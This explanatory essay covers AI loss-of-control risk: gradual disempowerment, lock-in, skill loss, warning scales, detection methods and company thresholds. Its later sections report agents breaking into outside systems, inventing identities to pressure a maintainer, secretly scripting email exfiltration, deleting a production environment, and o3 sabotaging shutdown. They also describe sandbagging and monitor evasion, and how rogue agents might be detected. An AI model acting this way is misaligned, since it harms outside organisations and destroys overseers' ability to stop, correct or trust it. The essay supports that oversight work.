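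If AI took over most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. A strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a boycott achieves little if the people boycotting have no money. The systems already reward some harmful behaviour, such as selling addictive products, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

The problem could then spread, because companies can use economic power to gain political influence, then use that influence to gain more economic power. People might eventually be unable to command resources or affect important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

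| System | Why it needs people now | How AI could reduce that need |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and spend what they earn | AI does the work and chooses investments and suppliers |
| Culture | People create and spread ideas, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI creates, selects and spreads ideas |
| States | People pay taxes, run offices and staff the police and army | AI profits provide the revenue, and AI runs offices and security forces |

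In the US, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. If AI replaced workers, companies would have less reason to make what people want, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

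Wages might not give much warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over a growing share of tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them. In that model, a worker whose pay had risen for years could be close to losing it.

The best existing evidence for implicit alignment comes from states that rely on oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison is imperfect, because oil states still need human officials and soldiers. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found oil.

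Competition explains why people might let themselves become dependent on AI. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may lose customers as a result. Governments face similar pressure from other countries, especially in defence. This pressure could leave people unable to take over from AI even if nobody wants that outcome and no AI system seeks power.

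People may also stop learning skills that AI cannot yet replace. A medical student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years might choose another speciality. If many students do the same, hospitals run short of radiologists and have to rely on AI sooner. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

Attempts to fix one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. They have to trust it to keep paying them even though it has less reason to listen to them.

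The loss of influence might be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people live comfortably while AI systems make a growing share of decisions, and economic growth hides the change. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The relative case resembles the prosperous economy that nobody could redirect, which had no score on the dollar scale for loss of control.

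Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is. Their argument requires AI to become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. If people remained essential to a large part of the economy, they would keep some of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues believe that intervention is still possible, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### How an arrangement could become permanent

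Bad governments have always ended eventually. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether this would still be true after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The paper is about lock-in, in which an arrangement persists because people can no longer change it.

Past institutions changed when foreign powers intervened, when rulers grew old and died, or when new technologies or social changes favoured different values. An institution run by AGI might be able to remove these sources of change.

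The institution must preserve its founders' intentions. A written constitution leaves gaps, and later judges fill them according to their own views. An AGI system could hold a far more detailed account of what the founders wanted, and engineers could protect it from corruption by keeping many copies and comparing them.

It must also carry out those intentions. Human officials retire, die or change their minds, and each new generation interprets its instructions a little differently. AGI systems could apply the original account to new situations as long as their hardware was maintained or replaced.

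Finally, it must prevent disruption by rebels, foreign powers or natural disasters. AGI could help here too, for instance by running security forces that never refuse an order.

*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that it would be technologically feasible for such institutions to pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This doesn't mean that anyone will build one.

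Preventing disruption looks like the hardest part of making a lock-in last. As long as several powerful countries compete, one can upset another's arrangements, so a lasting lock-in would probably need either a single dominant power or a stable agreement among several. The AGI systems would also have to follow their founders' intentions very reliably, which researchers don't yet know how to ensure.

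Lock-in theory helps explain why gradual disempowerment might last, even though it needs neither a dominant power nor a founder with a plan. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A society that ran without people would not have that limit.

Some lock-in is useful. Many countries make it hard to amend their constitutions so that a temporary majority can't abolish elections. But a very durable institution would preserve its founders' mistakes along with their good decisions.

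### Can people resist or reverse the process?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on sociology and the history of technology to argue that these scenarios portray people as far too passive. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback mostly pushes towards more AI. Jedlička also expects feedback in the other direction, because people who lose jobs or influence tend to organise against whatever they hold responsible.

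English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, demanded rules to protect its members from AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects countries to differ. The EU regulates more strictly and has stronger social protection than the US, while China's government tightly controls how companies use AI. He therefore thinks a uniform, worldwide loss of influence is unlikely.

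This is a convincing objection to the idea of a smooth decline, but it is weaker evidence about where the process would end. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machines. Strikes depend on the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. The screenwriters had influence because studios still needed scripts from people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance will be most effective early, when fewer people see a need for it.

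Jedlička himself describes forces that could make a reversal harder. He imagines a political bloc of AI companies, their employees and others whose livelihoods depend on AI. They would have good reasons to oppose restrictions even if they privately worried about the long-term effects.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, or tax AI revenues and use the money to support human work. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more from evading a rule when it cuts further into their profits, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind its rivals. Still, governments sometimes accept economic losses. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 despite the commercial damage, though the decision was easier because Californians had other ways to travel.

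People might also compete by using AI themselves. Chin and colleagues describe research on workers who used generative AI. Those who questioned and extended its answers learned to use AI better, and those who delegated only selected tasks improved in their own field. Workers who handed over both the analysis and the judgement gained neither kind of skill. Using AI can therefore help people stay capable, but the quickest way to use it may be the worst for their skills.

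Klarna, a payments company, shows that an organisation can reverse course. It reported that an AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with 11 for human staff. But service got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company committed to hiring people again.

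Klarna could do this because many people still knew how to answer customers' questions, and new staff could learn the job fairly quickly. If every company had replaced its customer-service workers 20 years earlier, Klarna would have had to train people without experienced staff to teach them.

### Losing control when no AI gains it

Chin and colleagues define control by people's ability to set attainable goals and reach them reliably, so they focus more on what people can still do than on what AI systems do. For example, a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a good harvest, however well the farm machinery follows commands.

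On this account, people can stay in control only if they can set goals and change them when circumstances change. They also need a way to observe a situation, decide what to do and act, and enough capacity to deal with whatever goes wrong. The people and systems carrying out smaller tasks must work towards the larger goal.

People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if people flood a court with AI-generated fake evidence, judges may become unable to settle cases fairly. The judges would then no longer control the court in any useful sense, and neither would the AI systems that produced the evidence.

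Recovering from a failure depends on the same abilities. A hospital whose AI scheduling system breaks down must choose a new goal, such as treating emergencies first, and have staff who can achieve it. Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations expand an AI system's role in small, reversible steps and keep a fallback for any work it takes over. If the system performs worse than the people it replaced, the organisation should return to the last arrangement that worked.

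Adopting AI in small, reversible steps may not be enough to preserve the ability to go back, because the steps can add up to something irreversible. A hospital that automates its pharmacy can return to manual work by borrowing pharmacists from another hospital, but not if every hospital has automated its pharmacy. Society as a whole also has no manager who could order a return to the previous arrangement.

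### The viability kernel

Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of control systems, described regulation as keeping important variables within acceptable limits. Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, a branch of mathematics that studies when this is still possible.

Let *x*ₜ be the state of a system at time *t*, such as its staff and equipment, and let *u*ₜ be the action people take. The next state depends on both:

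*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ)

Let *K* be the set of all acceptable states. The viability kernel contains the acceptable states from which at least one course of action keeps the system acceptable from then on:

Viab(*K*) = {*x*₀ in *K* : some sequence *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂, … keeps *x*ₜ in *K* for every *t* ≥ 0}

Suppose a car is heading straight for a cliff at 30 metres per second, on a road too narrow to turn. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 900 ÷ 16 ≈ 56 metres. The driver can still stop if they brake 60 metres from the edge. At 50 metres, the car is undamaged and still on the road, but it will go over the edge however hard the driver brakes.

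Every position on the road is in *K*, but only positions at least 56 metres from the edge are in the kernel at that speed. The boundary of the kernel is the point of no return. The driver passes it before anything has gone wrong, so someone who checked only whether the car was still on the road would miss it.

A system inside the kernel can still end in disaster if people choose badly. It can also be in the state of vulnerability that Stix and colleagues describe. Outside the kernel, the system will leave the acceptable states even if people make no further mistakes.

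The kernel depends on which actions are available. Better brakes would move the boundary closer to the cliff, and a parachute might move it past the edge. An analyst will therefore place the boundary too early if they overlook an option, and too late if they count on one that doesn't work.

For a whole society, nobody knows the function *f* or can list all the possible actions. People would also disagree about which states belong in *K*. Some would accept a comfortable life in which AI systems made the important decisions, and others would consider that a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues leave open the question of where such thresholds lie.

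### Forty operators

The calculation is easier for a single plant. Suppose an AI system runs a plant that employs 40 operators who could run it by hand. Manual running takes 20 people. Each year 10 per cent of the remaining operators leave, and the plant doesn't replace them. After *t* years, the number left is:

*N*(*t*) = 40 × 0.9ᵗ

The number of operators falls to 20 when *t* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9, or after about 6.6 years. If training an operator takes three years, it must begin by about year 3.6. At that point the plant still has 27 operators, seven more than it needs.

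| Year | Operators left | Can the plant run by hand? | Would training started now finish in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| 3.6 | 27 | Yes | Only just |
| 5 | 24 | Yes | No |
| 6.6 | 20 | Only just | No |
| 8 | 17 | No | No |

Here *K* contains every state with at least 20 operators, but the kernel's boundary is at 20 ÷ 0.9³, or about 27.4 operators. In year 5 the plant can still run by hand, and an emergency drill would succeed. But if the plant starts training new operators then, they will not qualify until year 8, after about 17 months in which it cannot run without AI.

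This calculation assumes that management can only train new people. Suppose it could also raise pay in year 5 and halve the share of operators who leave each year to 5 per cent. Three years later, just over 20 of the original operators would remain, and the trainees would arrive in time. With that option, the boundary falls to about 23.3 operators.

A longer training period moves the boundary the other way. If training an operator took seven years, the plant would need almost 42 people at the start of training to avoid a gap. If it had 40 on the day it stopped hiring, it would already be too late to avoid one.

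The headcount can also overstate the number of capable operators, because those who never run the plant by hand may forget how. If one in five can no longer do it, the plant has 32 capable operators at the start and falls below 20 after about 4.5 years. Training must then begin by about year 1.5, when 34 people are still on the payroll. Regular manual practice, which CISA and its partners recommend, would help management find out how many operators could take over.

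The gap isn't necessarily permanent. The plant could recruit operators from elsewhere, or it might happen not to need any for 17 months. The gap would be much harder to close if every plant in the industry had made the same choice at the same time, because there would be no operators to recruit and few people left to train new ones.

### Why going back costs more

Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on current conditions, so undoing the last step is not enough to return it to its earlier state.

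Suppose it costs £100 to make a batch of chemicals by hand. A plant closes its manual team when making a batch with AI costs less than £90. To reopen the team, it would have to recruit and train people and reinstall old equipment, so it does this only if the cost with AI rises above £140. If *c* is the cost with AI, the rule is:

close the manual team when *c* < 90; reopen it when *c* > 140

Suppose the government introduces a tax that raises the cost per batch from £85 to £110. A plant that still has a manual team would keep it, but a plant that has already closed its team wouldn't reopen it. If the government waited a year and the team closed in the meantime, it would need to add more than £55 per batch, instead of £25, to get the plant to reopen the team.

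Acting early generally helps more when the gap between the two thresholds is larger. Klarna's gap was fairly small because it could still find suitable workers. If nobody remained who could teach the work, the upper threshold might be so high that no realistic price would bring manual operation back, in which case hysteresis would have made the switch to AI a point of no return.

Other people's choices can widen the gap. Jedlička uses railways to explain lock-in. The US had more than 20 incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and afterwards one became the standard. A company that returned to its old gauge would have cut itself off from neighbouring railways, even if the old gauge was just as good. A bank that wanted to return to human clerks might face the same problem if its customers, suppliers and regulators all expected replies within a second.

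### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly tested whether clinicians got worse at working without AI after using it.

In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

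The drop is large enough to matter to patients, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. However, they didn't assign doctors or periods at random, so something else may have changed during those six months, such as the season or the mix of patients.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

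| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | Not included | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after using it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the doctors stopped using it, neither group differed significantly from its original performance. Between the first and last phases, six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

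The Norwegian results are reassuring but don't rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14. The inexperienced group also gained many months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes moved less when AI was marking the screen, so the Polish doctors may have developed a habit of searching less actively.

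Other results are more favourable to AI. Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years, though ordinary learning may have affected that result too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who first trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between them could explain the result.

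Airline pilots have long relied on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument reading and aircraft handling were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing a failed instrument. The study didn't follow pilots over time, so it couldn't measure how much skill any of them had lost.

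The pilots' results suggest that operators in the invented plant might remember how to turn a valve by hand but no longer be able to work out which valve to turn. A drill in which operators were told what had gone wrong would not test this ability.

These studies provide little evidence about whole societies because they tested people who had already learned a skill, still worked in the field and could practise again. Even if the Polish result is correct, a hospital could still perform colonoscopies without the AI, though it would find fewer growths.

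A small effect on individuals is also weak evidence that society is safe. A society can lose a skill without anyone getting worse at it, if experienced people retire and nobody replaces them. To detect this, researchers would need to count how many people start training, how many finish and how many are left to teach them. They would also need to find out whether a hospital or power company could work without AI for weeks while its suppliers and competitors had to do the same.

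## Warning signs and thresholds for action

By counting trainee radiologists, a hospital can tell years in advance that it will come to depend on AI. When an AI system starts to act outside its operators' control, the warning has to come from the system's behaviour, and people may have much less time to respond. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed a scale for such warnings. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a method from intelligence agencies, which decide in advance what signs would precede a threat and then look for them.

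### Seven indicators and six levels

The scale uses seven indicators, which are kinds of behaviour that could precede a loss of control.

| Indicator | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to comply |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get around human control |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstating or leaving out information |
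| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, data or human help beyond its permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less aligned after release |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a clear example of goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an AI system on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the system ignored it and kept running to the right. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which had looked the same as collecting the coin during training.

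The level of warning depends on where such behaviour appears, how often, and in what combinations. "Production" here means ordinary use outside research and testing.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No sign of the indicators anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings about the same indicator |
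| 3, high | Consistent patterns across production incidents, two or more indicators in the same system or context, or growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Failed control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and harm on a large scale |

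The scale also includes a threshold above which people cannot restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures. This is close to what Gruetzemacher calls an extremely costly recovery, rather than an impossible one. After a system crosses this threshold, a government might still regain control by destroying data centres, so the point of no return could lie beyond it.

### Rating the incidents of 2026

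In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents acting together during internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations.

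In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security test. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so 10 in 122 isn't a failure rate for ordinary products.

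The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed these incidents at Level 2, but its own indicators could support a higher rating.

| Incident | Indicators IST found | Level suggested by the number of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation | 3 |
| Anthropic's models | Unauthorised resource acquisition | No higher than 2 |
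| The UK test | Unauthorised resource acquisition, deception, manipulation | 4 |

The criteria for Level 3 end in "and/or", so two indicators in the same system appear to be enough. Level 4 is harder to interpret because its main criteria are listed with only semicolons between them. If any one of them is sufficient, the three indicators in the UK test put it at Level 4. If a case must meet all of them, the UK test does not qualify, because such incidents were not widespread and investigators found no resulting harm.

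IST justified Level 2 by noting that the behaviour had reached real systems and that all three incidents involved unauthorised resource acquisition. It didn't explain why the criteria for higher levels didn't apply. Rarity is a reasonable argument for the lower rating, but the scale doesn't give rarity more weight than the number of indicators.

Some indicators also require a judgement about an AI system's goals. IST judged that OpenAI's agents showed goal misgeneralisation because they were so focused on solving their test. But OpenAI had asked them to solve it, and the problem was the methods they used. An analyst who rejected this indicator would have only one left, which would make the case for Level 3 much weaker.

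Level 1 is hard to defend because the agents affected outside organisations, even though all three incidents began in evaluations. It became harder to defend on 9 October, when Anthropic described further unintended actions by its models, several during regular use. In one case, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

The scale also has no rule for classifying near misses. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The scripts might count as a sign of deception or as a plan that came to nothing.

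The scale may also be too coarse to show change. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to give a current level but reported that all seven indicators had already appeared across experiments, research and production, so the world may already have been at Level 2. If it was, the summer's incidents didn't change the level. Separate ratings for frequency, combination of behaviours and harm would show more and let analysts see where they disagreed.

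IST also identified three conditions the incidents shared: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents could reach the internet. These conditions may be more useful than the level because an operator can check them before starting a test, while the indicators appear only after an agent has misbehaved.

The American agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA have since proposed a simpler category. Their voluntary practices, published on 16 October, define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing it. Investigators can apply this definition without deciding whether the agent was scheming. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for a shared record of such incidents and near misses, listing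 the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The UK test shows the need for one, since IST counts 17 unsanctioned actions and Eurasia Review counts 19.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell already describes the year's events as significant losses of control. They wouldn't meet the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because people regained control without extreme cost. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and AI safety researchers, who have mostly treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment.

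### Detection from public information

IST had to rely largely on what companies and testers chose to publish. *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) examines what outsiders could find through open-source intelligence, the collection and comparison of publicly available information. Its researchers interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI system might leave. They rated each trace by how feasible it is to detect and how much it would reveal.

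| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users report manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High |
| Far more work than a task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial aim | High | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is doing | Medium | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections or copies on other computers | Low; high with regulatory access | High |
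| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

Traffic to cloud providers is useful for detecting rogue agents because most advanced models run on the computers of a few large providers, and an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of them each time it reasons about its next step. Cloud providers can see this traffic far better than outsiders can, but even they would have to distinguish a rogue agent from millions of paying customers. An agent running entirely on its own hardware would leave much less evidence.

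*Signals in the Noise* presents its methods as usable without help from AI companies or intelligence agencies, but its own ratings only partly support this. Copies of an AI system spreading to other computers would be among the clearest signs of an escape, yet the paper rates the feasibility of detecting them as low unless a regulator can demand private data.

The researchers consider a less dramatic scenario more urgent. An organisation deploys an agent legitimately, and the agent gradually exceeds its role. They cite a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. They also warn that people review an agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful. Monitoring the agent alone would miss this, so organisations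 would also have to monitor their reviewers, for instance with planted requests like Anthropic's.

Nobody had tested these methods on a real loss of control, because the researchers knew of no confirmed case. The summer's incidents offer a partial test, since investigators could check whether public traces appeared before the companies' announcements and how often the same traces appeared when nothing was wrong. Attacking a real company to do well in a test fits the sign "great skill applied to a trivial aim", but a sign is much easier to recognise after the event than beforehand.

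### A score based on behaviour in tests

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure the danger before release. They divide it into three factors with 13 aspects in total.

| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (*M*) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability (*C*) | Autonomy, cyber capability, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
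| Monitoring evasion (*E*) | Situational awareness, sandbagging (hiding abilities), deception, persuasion, sabotage |

They measure these aspects with 29 evaluation tasks, most of them from existing benchmarks. The tasks are tests of a model's behaviour and abilities, so they are neither 29 warning signs observed in the world nor 29 safeguards. The researchers combine the results into a score for each factor, then multiply:

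loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*

Multiplying factor scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 would give a model an overall score of 0.12. Multiplication reflects the idea that all three factors are necessary. A highly capable model with no misaligned motive would score zero, although a malfunction or a hijacked agent could still cause harm.

To test whether the score predicts failures, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each, or 400 cases. They counted a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and a second AI model, reading the record afterwards, didn't detect this. Across 13 models, the score correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the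 correlation was 0.57.

This is only a limited test against outcomes, because the outcomes are further model behaviour in simulations that the same researchers designed around the aspects in their score. Some scenarios also pushed the model towards the harmful act. In one published example, the agent's instructions included keeping a hidden copy of malicious code. A model that complied was following a bad instruction, which is dangerous but different from forming a bad goal by itself.

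The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider too low to enable a loss of control. Nobody knows what score would be high enough, because no real loss of control has occurred. The models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, which includes recognising the context they are in. A model that can recognise a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use, and its score would then be lower than its ordinary behaviour warrants.

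The framework is more convincing as a way to find a particular model's weaknesses. For one model, extra training on its worst motives cut the failure rate from 32 to 25 per cent with little loss of general ability. The rate fell further, to 22 per cent, when the monitor was told which kinds of evasion to expect. A developer can use these results even if the overall score does not predict a catastrophe.

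### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists have a method for spotting warning signs that doesn't require a list of bad behaviours. Some ecosystems change abruptly, as when a clear lake turns murky and stays that way. Before some of these shifts, the ecosystem recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues reviewed the theory and evidence in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009).

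Let *x*ₜ be a lake's distance from its normal state at time *t*. In a simple model:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* *x*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period, and *e*ₜ is a new random shock. As the lake gets closer to the shift, *a* rises towards 1. Each disturbance then lasts longer, so more of them overlap and the measurements swing more widely. If the shocks have variance *s*², the measurements have variance *s*² ÷ (1 − *a*²).

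| Share remaining after one period (*a*) | Periods until half the disturbance is gone | Variance of measurements, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

An ecologist can therefore look for wider swings, or for measurements that increasingly resemble the previous ones. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake to change its food web, and compared it with a similar lake they left alone. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

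The method works only if the pressure on the system builds up slowly compared with the system's recovery and weakens the forces that return it to normal. Researchers also need frequent, consistent measurements of a variable that reflects those forces. A single large shock can push a healthy system past its tipping point without its recovery slowing first.

False alarms are common because other changes can produce the same statistics. Stormier weather makes a lake's measurements swing more widely even if the lake recovers as quickly as ever. Boettiger and Hastings pointed out in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012) that if researchers study only systems that collapsed, they will find apparent warnings in some that collapsed by chance. Researchers also need to know how often the same pattern appears in systems that survived.

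A company might measure how long it takes to restore normal work after an AI agent fails. If this time grew from one hour to five for similar faults, the company might be losing its ability to take over from the agent. The increase could also mean that the company had begun using agents for harder jobs, or that staff had started recording delays more honestly.

Companies have very little data for estimating *a*. Suppose a company has 12 monthly measurements and the true value of *a* is 0.5. The standard error of the estimate is roughly √((1 − 0.5²) ÷ 12), or 0.25, so the 95 per cent range runs from about 0 (instant recovery) to about 1 (the edge of collapse). Ten years of data would narrow the range, but companies replace their models every few months, so the early measurements would describe a different system.

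Some points of no return also involve no slowing down. In the example of the plant with 40 operators, retirements alone made it too late to start training, while every drill still succeeded.

### Do thresholds trigger action?

A reliable warning is useful only if someone will act on it. *Responding to the Unknown*, a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes a participant in one of the institute's crisis exercises who said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which participants chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. A warning level wouldn't settle which response to choose unless governments had already agreed what to do while the cause was unknown.

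AI companies have tied some of their decisions to capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's first scheme, the 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company rated risks from low to critical and could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards were added. It could not develop a model further if the risk remained critical, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

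In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. It began releasing the model two days later, and justified this by saying it could restrict the dangerous functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities. This lets customers use the rest of the model and lets selected defenders look for weaknesses before attackers have similar tools.

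The release didn't necessarily break the 2023 rule, because that rule concerned the risk left after safeguards, whereas Astra's rating describes what the model can do. But to comply, OpenAI would have had to conclude that its safeguards reduced the risk from critical to medium. That conclusion depends on the refusals working against determined attackers and on nobody stealing the unrestricted model. OpenAI also stood to earn money from the release it was assessing.

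So the threshold triggered restrictions but did not stop the release. Someone who remembered the first framework might have expected it to stop the release of a model at the critical level.

Anthropic's earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped the pledge before reaching that point, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful rivals would set the pace of development and the world might be no safer.

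The argument has some force, since a pause by one company removes only that company's models from the market. But several companies can make the same argument at once, each citing the others as its reason to continue. A pledge that lapses under competition is also weakest when companies are most tempted to cut corners. To judge whether Anthropic will pause under the new policy, an outsider has to assess its lead over its rivals as well as its safeguards.

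By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reported his warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. His call is consistent with the February policy, because a joint slowdown would remove the competitive reason for continuing. Such a slowdown would need a threshold that no single company could rewrite, like those that trigger trading halts on stock exchanges, and a way for each company to check that the others had stopped.

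### Stand-down drills

Any organisation can run a stand-down drill to test whether its AI agents stop when told to. It orders them to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. Homeland Security News Wire argues that agents should get no system access until they pass such a drill, especially in national security and critical infrastructure. The first drill would therefore have to use a realistic copy of the organisation's systems, because the agents would not yet have access to the real ones.

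The drill shouldn't depend on the model complying. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Clearer instructions reduced such behaviour but did not eliminate it in every model. The stop order therefore has to work through the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) and through the systems that issue the model's credentials.

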